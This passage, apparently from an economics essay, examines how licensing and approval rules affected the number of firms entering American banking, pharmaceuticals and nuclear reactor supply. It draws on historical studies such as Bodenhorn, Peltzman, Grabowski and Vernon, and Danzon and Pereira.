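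Consolidation has since slowed. In *2024 in Review*, Kinch, Kraft and Schwartz (2025) found that its rate in 2024 was the lowest in two decades. The number of companies did not necessarily rise, because that also depends on how many new ones won approval.

A count of companies also doesn't show how the drugs are divided among them. According to Root, small companies sponsored most new drugs, yet Kinch and colleagues found that a handful of companies had come to control two thirds of them. Both can be true if large companies buy the small ones, or their drugs, after approval. Pfizer alone controlled 198 of the 1,453 drugs approved by 2013. Kinch and colleagues also found that marketing companies that do little or no research of their own had come to control more drugs. Each of these companies counts as one approval holder, just as Pfizer does.

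### Reactor vendors

Hibbs (2017), in *Does the U.S. Nuclear Industry Have a Future?*, puts the number of American nuclear reactor vendors at about half a dozen during the two decades when companies built nearly all of the country's plants. Together they installed around five reactors a year, or less than one each. After 1977, no company began building a reactor in the United States until 2013. By 2017 only two established American vendors remained, General Electric and Westinghouse.

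Those two survived mainly by selling fuel and engineering services, which earned them most of their money, rather than new reactors. They supplied about two thirds of the 450 nuclear plants then operating worldwide. The count of vendors can therefore overstate how many companies are ready to build a plant. It also misses changes of ownership. Westinghouse, for example, was mostly owned by the Japanese company Toshiba when it went bankrupt in 2017. The bankruptcy was a crisis for the industry, but Westinghouse continued under new owners, so the number of vendors stayed the same.

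At least some of the missing vendors were probably taken over, since Hibbs attributes part of the two survivors' market share to companies they had acquired. The word "established" excludes newer companies such as NuScale and TerraPower, which had reactor designs in 2017 but no commercial plant in operation. Counting every company with a design would make the industry look much more open, but a company with only a design is still far from selling a licensed reactor.

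Reactor operators outnumber vendors. The United States had about a hundred power reactors in 2017, each with one company responsible for operating it. Many companies ran several reactors, so there were well under a hundred operators. There could be more owners than operators, since several electricity suppliers can share ownership of one plant.

### Comparing the three industries

All three industries needed government permission, yet the United States has thousands of banks, well over a hundred companies that help originate new drugs, and a handful of reactor vendors. An industry that requires an entry licence can therefore have almost any number of firms.

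Licensing may still have had a large effect. If it had removed three quarters of the firms in each industry, then without it there would have been about 15,000 commercial banks, nearly 600 drug originators and eight reactor vendors. The industries would still rank in the same order, with the same ratios between them.

Part of the gap in firm numbers comes from the size of the market each firm competes in. Most banks have historically served a town or a region, so the national count includes banks from hundreds of separate local markets. A reactor vendor competes for orders across the whole country or abroad. A frontier developer can sell the same model almost everywhere, so in this respect it is more like a drug company or a reactor vendor than a small bank.

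Attributing to licensing only what remains after subtracting mergers, failures and falling demand can understate its effect, because licensing rules can contribute to mergers and falling demand. Compliance costs can encourage firms to merge, and strict safety rules can make reactors so expensive that electricity companies stop ordering them. But attributing every lost reactor order to licensing would overstate its effect, since lower natural gas prices would reduce orders even if the rules became easier.

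Congress passed its main drug approval laws in 1938 and 1962, but the number of companies with approved drugs rose from fewer than 20 around the time of the first law to about 60 by the 1980s. Product approval therefore did not stop the industry from growing during those decades. These counts cannot show whether it would have grown faster without the rules, or whether buyers' greater trust in approved drugs helped bring in some of the companies.

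## Bank entry before and after the chartering rules changed

The number of banks depends on mergers and failures as well as openings, so several economists have studied openings alone, comparing them before and after a change in the law. This comparison is reliable only if nothing else that affects openings changed at the same time. American examples include an 1838 New York law that made bank charters much easier to get and a 1935 federal law that made them harder to get.

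### New York's free banking law of 1838

Before 1838, every new bank in New York needed an act of the state legislature. In 1812, lobbyists for the Bank of America (unrelated to the modern one) gave so much money to members of both parties that the governor suspended the legislature for sixty days. The legislature granted the charter soon after it returned. From 1821, the state constitution also required a two-thirds majority for each charter, which made legislators' votes more valuable. *Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York* (Bodenhorn 2004) reports that by the 1830s the ruling Democratic faction was giving charters and bank shares to its supporters.

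Public anger at this favouritism and a sharp downturn brought the rival Whigs to power, and the law of 1838 took the decision away from legislators. Anyone who met a minimum capital requirement could now open a bank by depositing government bonds or mortgages with a state official, who in return issued banknotes that the bank could lend. If the bank later refused to exchange them for coin, the official could sell the bonds to repay the noteholders.

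Earlier studies disagreed about whether free banking laws increased entry. Kenneth Ng found that bank assets in states with free banking grew no faster than elsewhere, while Andrew Economopoulos and Heather O'Neill found that entry there responded more to economic conditions. Bodenhorn compares counties in New York with counties in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, in 1830–37 and again in 1850–57. Both periods were long expansions that ended in a financial panic. Massachusetts had granted charters freely since the 1820s and Pennsylvania remained restrictive until 1860, so neither changed its policy much between the two periods. Bodenhorn controls for each county's population and past growth, and in some versions also for urbanisation, existing bank capital, or employment in trade and manufacturing.

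In the 1830s, the expected number of new banks in a New York county was about a fifth of that in a similar Massachusetts county. In the 1850s, it was 1.2 to 1.5 times the Massachusetts number. Massachusetts went through the same booms and panics, so national economic conditions cannot explain the change. Something else particular to New York might have contributed, but it would have had to be very large. The 1830s were not an unusually strict period in New York either, since the state chartered or rechartered 71 banks in the nine years after 1829, compared with 14 in the previous decade.

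Bank capital did not follow the same pattern. In the 1850s, it grew by about $6 less per person in an average New York county than in a similar Massachusetts one, and new capital no longer went mainly to populous and fast-growing counties. Across New York, bank capital still rose from about $15 per person in 1850 to $29 in 1860, but Massachusetts started at $37 and added more than New York did.

Bodenhorn attributes the shortfall partly to the bond requirement. A bank with an old charter could issue notes worth up to twice its capital and did not have to buy bonds to back them. A free bank had to put much of its money into bonds, which left less to lend. In 1849, outside New York City and Albany, the remaining chartered banks had lent $1.80 for each dollar of capital and the free banks only $1.18. This probably made shares in free banks less attractive, but New York did not collect the dividend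 figures needed to check this.

Evidence from Massachusetts also suggests that the requirement was costly. The state passed its own free banking law in 1851, but hardly anyone used it, and founders kept asking the legislature for charters. Founders in New York no longer had that choice, because their legislature granted no more bank charters before the Civil War. The number of banks in New York rose because the 1838 law had replaced one barrier with a much lower one.

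### Cheaper national charters in 1875 and 1900

When Congress created national banks in the 1860s, it copied New York's bond requirement and added other barriers. The main ones were a capital minimum of $50,000 even in small towns, a ban on ordinary mortgage loans, and a national limit on the total value of banknotes that all national banks had to share (Sylla 1969, *Federal Policy, Banking Market Structure, and Capital Mobilization in the United States*).

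Congress removed the limit on banknotes in 1875. In the same year, the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who charters national banks, began to approve every application that met the legal requirements. The economist Ross Robertson describes this change in a history published in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *The National Banking Review* (1967). Only 107 national banks opened that year, compared with 71 in 1874, according to *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*. Easier chartering made little difference because few people wanted a charter. Sylla explains that bond prices had risen, so issuing notes was becoming much less profitable.

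The response was much greater after 1900, when Congress halved the minimum capital to $25,000 for towns of up to 3,000 people. Founders opened more than 4,600 national banks over the next decade, nearly two thirds of them with less capital than the old minimum. Sylla treats this as evidence of how effective the barrier had been.

The entry of small national banks after 1900 is good evidence that the capital rule had kept them out, but weaker evidence that the rule had reduced the total number of banks. The law of 1900 also made issuing banknotes more profitable. Many small towns could already have a bank under a state charter, which usually required less capital. In the South, for example, banks without a national charter had average capital of only $39,000 in 1900. Some founders who took a national charter after 1900 would probably have opened a state bank otherwise.

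### The needs test of 1935

Many people blamed the bank failures of the early 1930s on excessive competition. Kreps, in *Modernizing Banking Regulation*, argues that this view led Congress to restrict new charters, branches and the interest banks could pay. States soon passed similar entry restrictions, so the fall in bank openings after 1935 may reflect state as well as federal law.

The Banking Act of 1935 gave federal regulators some control over the entry of state banks through deposit insurance. A new state-chartered bank could insure its deposits only if the FDIC approved it or it joined the Federal Reserve System. In principle it could open uninsured, but by the mid-1960s, 13,876 of the country's 14,324 banks had insurance, which suggests that few founders thought it wise to go without.

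Kreps also describes how the Comptroller's office handled an application for a national charter in the 1960s. An examiner visited the proposed location and reported on the managers, the capital, the likely deposits and earnings, the public's need for a bank, and the competition.

In the best-known estimate of the effect, Peltzman (1965, *Entry in commercial banking*) compared entry before the Act with entry from 1936 to 1962. After allowing for changes in bank profits, he concluded that the restrictions had cut the rate of entry by at least half.

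High profits attract new firms, so it seems sensible to allow for profits, but restricting entry also raises them. Edwards and Edwards (1974), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Regulation*, reanalysed Peltzman's data with this problem in mind.

An example with invented numbers shows how the error arises. Suppose that without the restriction, banks would earn 8 percent and new banks would open at a rate of 1.4 percent a year. The restriction cuts the entry rate by half, to 0.7 percent, and existing banks earn 10 percent because they have fewer rivals. Now suppose that each extra percentage point of profit normally raises the entry rate by half a point. A researcher who sees profits of 10 percent will expect an entry rate of 2.4 percent and conclude that the restriction cut entry by 71 percent. This estimate is too high because profits would have been only 8 percent without the restriction.

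If the government lifted the restriction overnight, entry might well jump to the researcher's figure of 2.4 percent until competition brought profits back down. A surge after a reform can therefore be larger than the amount of entry the old rule had prevented in a normal year.

Edwards and Edwards concluded that Peltzman had overstated the effect, but that the restrictions had still reduced entry substantially. Entry and profits influence each other, and the usual way to separate them is to estimate them jointly. Edwards and Edwards did not do this, so their estimate is open to some of the same doubt.

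The alternative is to compare the raw entry rates without accounting for profits. In the Federal Reserve's figures, the rate averaged about 1.7 percent a year from 1921 to 1935 and 0.7 percent from 1936 to 1962. These rounded rates imply a fall of about 59 percent, which is larger than Peltzman's figure of about 50 percent.

The size of the fall depends on whether reopened banks count as new. The earlier average leaves out 1933 and 1934, when a very large number of suspended banks reopened, but includes re-openings in every other year because the published figures offer no other consistent definition for the whole period. A reopened bank gives customers another choice, but it is not a new firm. If a quarter of the openings in the earlier period were re-openings, the rate for new banks would have been about 1.3 percent, and the fall would be 45 percent. If the share was 40 percent, the fall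 would be about 31 percent. These shares are illustrative, but re-openings were especially common from 1931 to 1935, and the average still includes three of those five years.

### Comptroller Saxon and the recovery of entry

The needs test stayed in the law, but entry recovered, averaging about the same rate from 1962 to 1983 as in 1921–35. The recovery is clearest in the early 1960s, after James Saxon became Comptroller in November 1961 and began to approve national charters much more freely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Studies in Banking Competition and the Banking Structure* (1966) gives the following numbers of new commercial banks.

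| Year | All new banks | With a national charter | With a state charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–60 (yearly average) | 91.4 | 18.6 | 72.8 |
| 1961 | 112 | 26 | 86 |
| 1962 | 185 | 65 | 120 |
| 1963 | 300 | 164 | 136 |
| 1964 | 341 | 205 | 136 |

State charters offer a rough comparison, because state and national banks faced the same economy. Between 1961 and 1964, state charters rose by 58 percent. If national charters had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 41 in 1964 instead of 205. By this estimate, Saxon's policy accounts for about 164, or almost half, of all new banks that year.

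The comparison is flawed, though, because the two types of charter were substitutes. Some founders who went to Saxon might otherwise have obtained a state charter, so the policy may have added fewer banks than the calculation suggests. But it may have added more if state officials approved more applications to keep up with Saxon.

Saxon kept the needs test. The office still assessed public demand, likely profits and the effect on competitors, and it sometimes stopped granting charters in a market that it thought was nearly full. But it changed its view of whom the test should protect. In its policy statement, the office accepted that limits on entry could help keep the banking system sound, but denied that existing banks had any right to protection from competition, noting that "a new competitor is rarely welcome in any industry". So the same statutory test could produce about 20 national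 banks a year under one set of officials and 200 under another.

The surge was short. National chartering slowed from mid-1964, and by 1966, Saxon's last year in office, the overall entry rate had fallen back to its earlier level. Part of the surge probably came from a backlog. The Comptroller's office said the new banks were meeting demand left unfilled before 1961, as well as demand from the growing economy.

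Saxon's policy cannot explain the whole recovery in bank entry. The number of new banks had already risen from 62 in 1951 to 137 in 1960, before he arrived, and it rose sharply again from 1968, after he had left. Regulators may have been relaxing the test gradually since about 1950. Higher profits might also have attracted more founders, but with open entry, new competition would probably have reduced those profits well before 1983.

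Entry may still have been restricted even though the rate returned to 1.7 percent. Farming areas were struggling in the 1920s and had far more banks than they could support, whereas the economy grew strongly for much of the later period. If entry had been equally easy, the later rate might have been higher. Under the model of price controls, caps on deposit interest could also have drawn in new banks.

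### Rivalry between chartering agencies

Applicants who can choose between regulators are harder to keep out because they can try another agency if one refuses. An agency that is much stricter than its rivals will also gradually have fewer banks to supervise, which gives officials a reason to be lenient.

State and federal authorities competed to charter American banks from the 1880s to the 1920s. State charters usually required less capital, lower reserves and less supervision, and by 1907 state banks outnumbered national banks by nearly two to one. Lawrence Murray, Comptroller from 1908 to 1913, tried to end the charter race, but growth in the number of national banks barely slowed. Existing banks also switched to state charters. In the three years before 1927, 253 national banks did so, taking more than $1 billion in resources with them, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the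 Currency's history. Officials who wanted fewer and stronger banks risked overseeing fewer banks themselves while the total kept growing.

Deposit insurance weakened this rivalry. The states could still issue charters, but a state charter was worth much less without insurance, which only a federal agency could provide. A national charter came with insurance, so the Comptroller could let new banks in more easily than any state official could, and Saxon's leniency had a large effect.

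Federal power remained divided among the Comptroller, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, so some rivalry survived, but it did not keep entry high from 1936 to 1960. Having several agencies helps applicants only if at least one is willing to approve more banks and can give founders everything they need to operate. Savings and loan associations later gained more of the powers of banks, which made their federal regulator another possible rival to these agencies.

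Kreps wanted national banks to face almost no test beyond a check on the founders' character and competence. Deposit insurance would protect customers, and banks that took more risk with less capital would pay higher premiums. Kreps thought this was a better way to open up banking than rivalry between state and federal chartering, and regarded the division between the two as a historical accident that had held back reform.

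### What else changed in the 1930s

The difference in entry before and after 1935 is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be chance variation between years. This does not show that the Act caused it, because several other things that affect entry changed at about the same time. Some of these changes make the law look more restrictive than it was, and others hide part of its effect.

| Other change | Likely effect on entry | Effect on the comparison |
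|---|---|---|
| Depression and war | Fewer openings after 1935 | Overstates the law's effect |
| Far fewer bank failures | Fewer towns needing a replacement bank after 1935 | Overstates the law's effect |
| Deposit insurance | More openings, since customers can trust a new bank | Understates the law's effect |
| Caps on deposit interest | More openings, where regulators allow them | Understates the law's effect |
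| Stricter national chartering in the 1920s | Fewer openings before 1935 | Understates the law's effect |

The fall in bank failures may be the most important reason that fewer new banks opened. More than 5,000 banks suspended business between 1921 and 1929, while most of the economy was prosperous, and about 9,000 more failed in the next four years. Each closure left customers who might support a new bank, or a closed bank that might reopen. From 1952 to the middle of 1965, only 62 banks failed nationwide, so founders would have had fewer opportunities to replace a failed bank even without a needs test.

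Entry was also somewhat restricted before 1935, although economists sometimes call that period "free banking". During the 1920s, three successive Comptrollers made national charters harder to get because they were worried by bank failures in farming states. Otherwise, the entry rate before the Act would probably have been higher and the fall after it larger.

The Depression does not explain well why so few banks opened in the later part of the period. Between 1946 and 1960, the economy grew by 56 percent after inflation, yet new banks opened at only about 0.65 percent a year. New branches met some of the demand, but even in the states that mostly prohibited them, the number of bank offices grew by just 10 percent. These figures come from Saxon's office, which was defending its own policy, but they make it unlikely that nobody wanted to start a bank. The rush of applicants in 1963 and 1964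 is further evidence that people did.

A rule's effect is easier to isolate when the rule applies in some places and not in others at the same time. In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018) use the old capital rule for national banks, which required twice as much capital in towns with more than 6,000 people. Towns just above and just below that cutoff had the same federal banking law and much the same economy, so the capital rule is the most likely reason for any sudden difference between them. The Act of 1935 had no such cutoff, so its effect is harder to isolate.

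The entry rates give a rough idea of how many banks the restrictions kept out. The country averaged about 14,000 commercial banks from 1936 to 1962, so an annual entry rate of 0.7 percent means about 2,600 opened. If the restrictions cut entry by half, they kept out another 2,600. If they caused the whole fall from 1.7 percent, they kept out about 3,800. If all of the missing banks had opened and survived, the industry would have been 20 to 28 percent larger than the roughly 13,400 banks it had at the end of 1962. The likely difference is smaller because some would have failed or merged by then.

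## Drug makers before and after the approval rules changed

Drug law is mostly federal, so each change reached every American company at once. Researchers have therefore compared the country with its own past or with Britain, rather than comparing states as Bodenhorn did for banks. They have also tended to count new drugs rather than companies. Congress tightened the rules in 1902 and 1962, and made some kinds of entry easier between 1983 and 1992.

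### Licensed vaccine makers

In late 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died of tetanus from contaminated diphtheria antitoxin. Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which created the establishment licence for vaccine makers. According to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, the first regulations under the Act required producers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins to renew their licences every year and accept inspections, and officials could revoke a licence.

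The vaccine business had been easy to enter. Local doctors ran "vaccine farms", where they infected calves with a mild virus and collected smallpox vaccine from the sores. In the first round of inspections, officials visited ten plants and refused licences to four, two of which then corrected their faults. Several other producers closed to avoid an inspection. Eight American establishments then had licences. *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* counts 13 licences by 1903, two of them foreign, so its count may include some issued slightly later.

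The Act therefore removed some producers straight away. Larger companies welcomed this, and Parke-Davis of Detroit told officials that the regulations "cannot be too stringent for us". But the industry later grew under the same kind of licence. The United States had 26 licensed vaccine manufacturers in 1967, according to *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011).

The number of vaccine makers then fell quickly. Vaxopedia (2016) quotes the vaccine scientist Paul Offit, who counts 26 companies in 1967, 17 in 1980 and five in 2004. Danzon and Pereira give 12 for 2002. The 2002 and 2004 figures probably differ because some licensed companies made only specialised vaccines. The Institute of Medicine's *Financing Vaccines in the 21st Century* (2003) also found that five companies made all the vaccines Americans routinely received.

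Mergers account for part of the decline. Other companies bought ten of the 39 firms that held a vaccine licence between 1901 and 2003, and another 12 left the business. Some of the earliest licensees are now part of large companies. Mulford, the first private American company to sell diphtheria antitoxin, merged into Sharp & Dohme in 1929 and then into Merck in 1953. A vaccine laboratory that opened in Swiftwater, Pennsylvania, in 1897 and held licence number 4 eventually became part of Sanofi Pasteur.

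### Why vaccine makers left

Licensing alone cannot explain a decline that began 65 years after licences were first required. But holding a licence became more expensive. In 1972, for example, regulators began to require proof that older vaccines worked, ending an exemption that dated from 1962. Companies also faced low prices, lawsuits and a powerful new customer, the federal government.

Vaccine prices are low partly because few production costs depend on the number of doses. The Institute of Medicine reports that 60 percent of production costs are fixed, 25 percent depend on the number of batches, and 15 percent depend on the number of doses. These figures exclude research and sales staff. Once a company has made a batch, it gains by selling at any price above the small remaining cost, because unsold vaccine soon expires. If two companies with equivalent vaccines keep undercutting each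 other, the price can fall until it covers only about 15 percent of production costs, and eventually one of them leaves the market.

This competition is much harsher than in the free-entry model, where the price stayed well above the cost of making one more unit. In the extreme case, only one company would survive, whatever the licence cost. Danzon and Pereira argue that most American vaccine markets are close to this case.

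They tested the idea on 241 vaccine licences, each covering one product made at one plant. Companies had given up 179 of these licences by 2003, only three of them before 1970. For each year, they estimated how the chance of withdrawal varied with competition, government purchasing and other factors. A vaccine with no competitor was less than half as likely to leave the market as one with competitors. Each additional direct competitor raised the chance of withdrawal by about 3 percent, and the arrival of new products raised it by 2 to 3 percent.

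The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to buy vaccines for poor children in 1966, and until 1993 it gave its whole order to the lowest bidder. By the late 1990s the public sector bought more than half of all childhood vaccines. The researchers found no significant link between vaccine withdrawals and the amount the CDC bought or the price it paid. Government demand may have lowered prices while raising sales. Vaccines that federal advisers recommended for universal use were about 60 percent less likely to be withdrawn.

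Manufacturers were also complaining about public buyers long before the number of vaccine makers began to fall. In *The Alleged Serum Trust*, from the early 1900s, a manufacturer protested that Chicago's health department had played producers off against one another until they lost money on every sale. The manufacturer had an obvious interest in saying so, and the number of vaccine makers rose for decades afterwards.

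Liability is harder to dismiss as a reason companies left the vaccine market. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories sold a polio vaccine containing live virus, which caused at least 56 cases of paralysis and five deaths. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but held it liable anyway, according to a New York Academy of Sciences report of a talk by Offit. Three of the four makers of the whooping cough vaccine later left the market after lawsuits over it. In 1986 Congress set up a no-fault compensation programme for children injured by vaccines. Danzon and Pereira found no significant effect of this programme on withdrawals, though many of the companies most worried about lawsuits had already left by then.

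The risk of withdrawal was much lower before 1966, but the study cannot separate the effects of three of the main possible causes because they came at about the same time. In 1966 the CDC began buying vaccines and an influential legal guide endorsed strict liability for products, while the stricter drug law of 1962 was still taking effect.

Influenza vaccine is a cleaner case, because the government bought less than 20 percent of it and did not set its price. Four companies supplied the American market in 1999. The FDA then cited Parkedale for breaking manufacturing standards and ordered it to stop production. Parkedale left the market and wrote off about $45 million rather than pay for the upgrade. Wyeth, which was fined $30 million for violations in 2000, announced its departure in 2002, leaving only two makers of the injected vaccine.

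Enforcing the licence clearly helped push these companies out, but they might have paid for the improvements if the vaccine had earned more or demand had been easier to predict. The number of influenza vaccine makers recovered from three in 2004 to five in 2010 without any loosening of the licence standards, after the government gave grants for new factories and recommended the vaccine to about 100 million more people.

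### The 1962 amendments and the fall in new drugs

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 followed the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. The amendments required proof that a drug worked and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. Under the 1938 law, the agency's safety review had taken seven months on average. By the early 1970s, developing a new drug took eight to ten years and cost more than $10 million.

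The best-known study of the 1962 amendments' effect is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the drug market before 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced afterwards without the amendments. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an article critical of the agency, the model predicted about 41 a year. The actual average for 1963–70 was about 16. Peltzman attributed the gap to the amendments and estimated that they harmed patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs would have.

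This prediction depends on the assumption that the old pattern would have continued. Critics pointed out that new drug introductions had peaked at the end of the 1950s and were already falling before the amendments took effect. Some companies may have held back because they expected stricter rules, although the same expectation would have given others a reason to hurry. Peltzman's baseline is an average over many years, so it does not depend on the peak alone. But if introductions had begun to decline for other reasons, his estimate of the law's effect would include that decline.

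The number of new drugs may have fallen because researchers had already made the easiest discoveries. The antibiotics and other drug families of the 1940s and 1950s had produced dozens of related medicines, and the next ones may have been harder to find. This would have reduced the number of new drugs everywhere, whereas the amendments applied only in the United States.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain. Companies in both countries had to spend much more on research for each new drug after 1962, which supports the idea that discovery was becoming harder. But the increase was larger in the United States, and they estimated from the difference that the additional regulation had roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug. In the free-entry example, doubling the cost of entry reduced the number of firms from nine to six.

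Britain is an imperfect comparison because it tightened its own drug rules during the 1960s and the same multinational companies did research in both countries. British rules would have raised costs in Britain, and American rules may have discouraged British research on drugs meant for the American market. Either would make the estimated effect of the amendments too small.

### Fewer companies with new drugs

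In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon counted both the new drugs and the companies behind them. "Ethical" drugs were those that companies promoted to doctors. The table measures a drug's importance by its sales in its first three full years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
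| Share of new-drug sales: four most successful innovators | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Share of new-drug sales: four largest drug companies | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Share of all drug sales: four largest drug companies | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The number of companies with a new drug fell by more than half, partly because companies introduced fewer drugs, which left more of them with none in any five-year period. Suppose that 52 companies each had the same chance of producing any given drug. With 233 drugs, about 51 of them would have at least one, as in the first period. With 76 drugs, about 40 would. Real companies were not equally productive, and one that produced a single drug in the first period could easily have produced none in the last, so the number would have fallen further. The drop in new drugs could therefore explain a good part of the fall to 23, though it is hard to say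 how much.

The same problem affects the share of the four most successful innovators, because a few successes count for more when there are fewer drugs. The fourth row of the table is better evidence because it ranks companies by total sales, so having fewer drugs does not automatically raise the figure. The four largest companies accounted for about a quarter of new-drug sales until 1966 and almost half in 1967–71. The delay makes sense if many drugs launched in the mid-1960s had begun testing under the old rules, but one or two very successful drugs could also have raised the figure a lot.

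Large companies had an advantage under the new rules because they could operate abroad. All eight of the leading innovators in 1967–71 had factories in at least eight foreign countries. They could start selling a drug elsewhere while they were still testing it for the FDA. Two thirds of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain in 1960–62 had reached the American market first. Of those introduced in Britain in 1972–74, about two thirds either reached the American market later or had not reached it at all. The FDA was reluctant to accept foreign trials, but testing abroad still helped because fewer than one in ten drugs that entered human testing ever reached the market. A multinational could eliminate the failures abroad and repeat only the promising trials in the United States.

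The number of companies with approved drugs rose over the long run, to about 60 by the 1980s. If 51 companies introduced a new drug in 1957–61 alone, most of that growth probably came before 1962. The two counts may use different definitions, but the growth is better evidence about the 1938 law than about the stricter 1962 law.

### Patents, marketing and the size of drug companies

The last row of the table shows no change in the largest companies' share of all drug sales. *Technology, Regulation, and Market Structure in the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry* (Temin, 1979) found the same over a longer period. Drug companies became much larger after the Second World War, but the industry did not become more concentrated. *The Evolution of the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry* (Temin, 1978) reports that the four largest companies' share stayed between 22 and 28 percent for two decades after 1947,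 and that the eight largest companies' share fell from 44 to 40 percent by 1968.

Temin traces the growth of these companies to changes well before 1962. Nobody had a patent on penicillin itself, and 19 American companies were making it in 1944. The share of the five largest fell from 88 to 43 percent by 1950, while the price dropped from $3,955 a pound to $282. Then the Patent Office decided that companies could patent new antibiotics. Several companies used their patents to keep production to themselves, and the price of the main new antibiotics stayed the same from 1951 to 1961.

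The 1938 law contributed in an unexpected way. Its regulations created a class of drugs that patients could buy only with a doctor's prescription. Doctors did not pay for the drugs and often did not know what they cost, so a higher price reduced sales only slightly. Temin shows why this encouraged companies to sell their own drugs instead of licensing them to rivals. If a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by 1.25 percent, the most profitable price is

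1.25 / (1.25 − 1) = 5 times the cost of production

If competing licensees made the drug, the patent owner would have had to charge them a royalty of four fifths of the price to earn the same profit as it would as the only seller. Few companies would have paid that openly, and politicians would have objected. Patent owners therefore built their own sales forces. Pfizer had ten sales representatives in early 1950 and more than 300 by late 1951.

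Rising costs of drug approval can therefore explain only some of large companies' advantages. Marketing already favoured them in the 1950s, when approval was quick and new drugs were plentiful. Temin's concentration figures stop in 1968, too soon to show the full effect of the 1962 amendments. They also include sales of older drugs, which a company could keep selling for years after it stopped inventing new ones.

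### Whether small companies bore the loss

If approval costs hurt small companies most, their research should have suffered more than large companies' research. Thomas tested this in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) by grouping American companies by research spending. He used British trends to estimate how productive their research would have been without the FDA's rules.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that British companies' output of new drugs per dollar of research fell by 50 percent, while over the same years it fell by 80 percent at small American companies and by 55 percent at large ones. Without the American rules, both American groups would have kept 50 percent of their old productivity. The small companies kept only 20 percent, so the rules reduced their productivity by three fifths. The large companies kept 45 percent, so the rules reduced theirs by one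 tenth.

Thomas found that small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity, while the largest had only moderate losses. The largest companies seemed to benefit overall, because they gained more sales from reduced competition than they lost through less productive research. This supports Grabowski and Vernon's explanation for the growing share of the largest companies.

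The method works only if British trends are a fair guide for American companies of every size. If discovery had become harder mainly in the kinds of research that small American companies did, Thomas would wrongly attribute their losses to the FDA. His study also measures research productivity, not closures. A company whose research fails can keep selling older drugs, switch to copying other companies' products or sell itself to a rival. The study is good evidence that small companies lost more than large ones, but it does not show how many disappeared as a result.

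### Cheaper approval for copies

Until 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug first approved after 1962 usually had to prove again that it was safe and effective. Few companies found this worthwhile, since they would have to share the market with the original and probably with other copies. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created an abbreviated application, which let the maker of a generic drug rely on the original trials if it showed that its version contained the same active ingredient and reached the bloodstream at a similar rate and in a similar amount. In return, the act extended the original manufacturers' patents to make up for some of the time they spent on testing and review.

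Generics rose from about 19 percent of American prescriptions in 1984 to roughly 90 percent in recent years. The Act was one cause. State laws had also begun to let pharmacists substitute a generic for the brand that a doctor prescribed, and insurers later charged patients less for choosing the generic. But neither change would have achieved much if few companies could afford to get a copy approved.

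A share of prescriptions does not show how many companies there are, as ten large generic makers could supply as much as a hundred small ones. The 2017 rule change gives more direct evidence on entry. That year Congress renewed the law under which generic makers pay fees to fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency lowered other barriers. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that significantly more entry and lower prices followed. According to its model, easier entry for generics discourages companies from inventing drugs, but consumers gain more from lower prices than they lose from reduced innovation.

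Vaccines offer a rough comparison because the abbreviated route did not cover them. A company copying an existing vaccine still had to run new clinical trials, according to Danzon and Pereira. After 1984, many copies of ordinary drugs came to market, while the number of vaccine makers continued to shrink. Some of this difference comes from demand, since patients may take a pill every day for years but need only a few doses of most vaccines. Still, the difference is consistent with the idea that the cost of repeating trials, rather than the need for approval itself, had kept many copies off the market.

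### Rare diseases and user fees

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 tried to encourage treatments for diseases that affect too few people, usually fewer than 200,000 in the United States, for companies to have much reason to study them. For seven years after approving such a drug, the FDA will not normally approve the same drug from another company for the same disease. The company can also claim a tax credit for part of the cost of its clinical trials.

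Small companies may find the seven years of protection more useful than the tax credit, because a new company with no profits has no tax to reduce. The protection also makes the company easier to sell, since the buyer knows it won't have to compete with an identical product. The Act can therefore increase the number of drug companies while limiting the competition for each drug.

About half of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2024 were for rare diseases. Some of them would have appeared without the Act, because advances in genetics have made many rare diseases easier to treat. Insurers' willingness to pay very high prices has probably helped too.

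In 1992 Congress introduced user fees, which drug companies pay when they apply for approval. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, and the typical review time fell from around two years to around one. At the 10 percent return assumed earlier, earnings that arrive a year sooner are worth 10 percent more, which could easily outweigh the fee. In 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was a little over $4 million, while *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.3 billion in 2005. The fee is about a third of 1 percent of that cost, far below the roughly 10 percent needed to remove a firm in the free-entry example.

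The fee could still be a problem for a small company that had spent nearly all its money on trials. The 1992 law therefore let companies with fewer than 500 employees and no drug on the market pay half the fee, a year late. Since the late 1990s, small companies have usually paid nothing for their first application. They still have to pay for the trials, which cost hundreds of times more than the fee.

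### Small originators and large sellers

Small companies avoid much of the cost of trials by having a larger company pay for them. A typical small company is built around one or two potential drugs, often from university research. It uses investors' money to pay for laboratory work and early tests on people. If the results are good, a large company may buy the drug or the whole business, run the final trials and sell the drug through its own sales force. Or it may license the drug, paying some money at the start and more if the drug succeeds.

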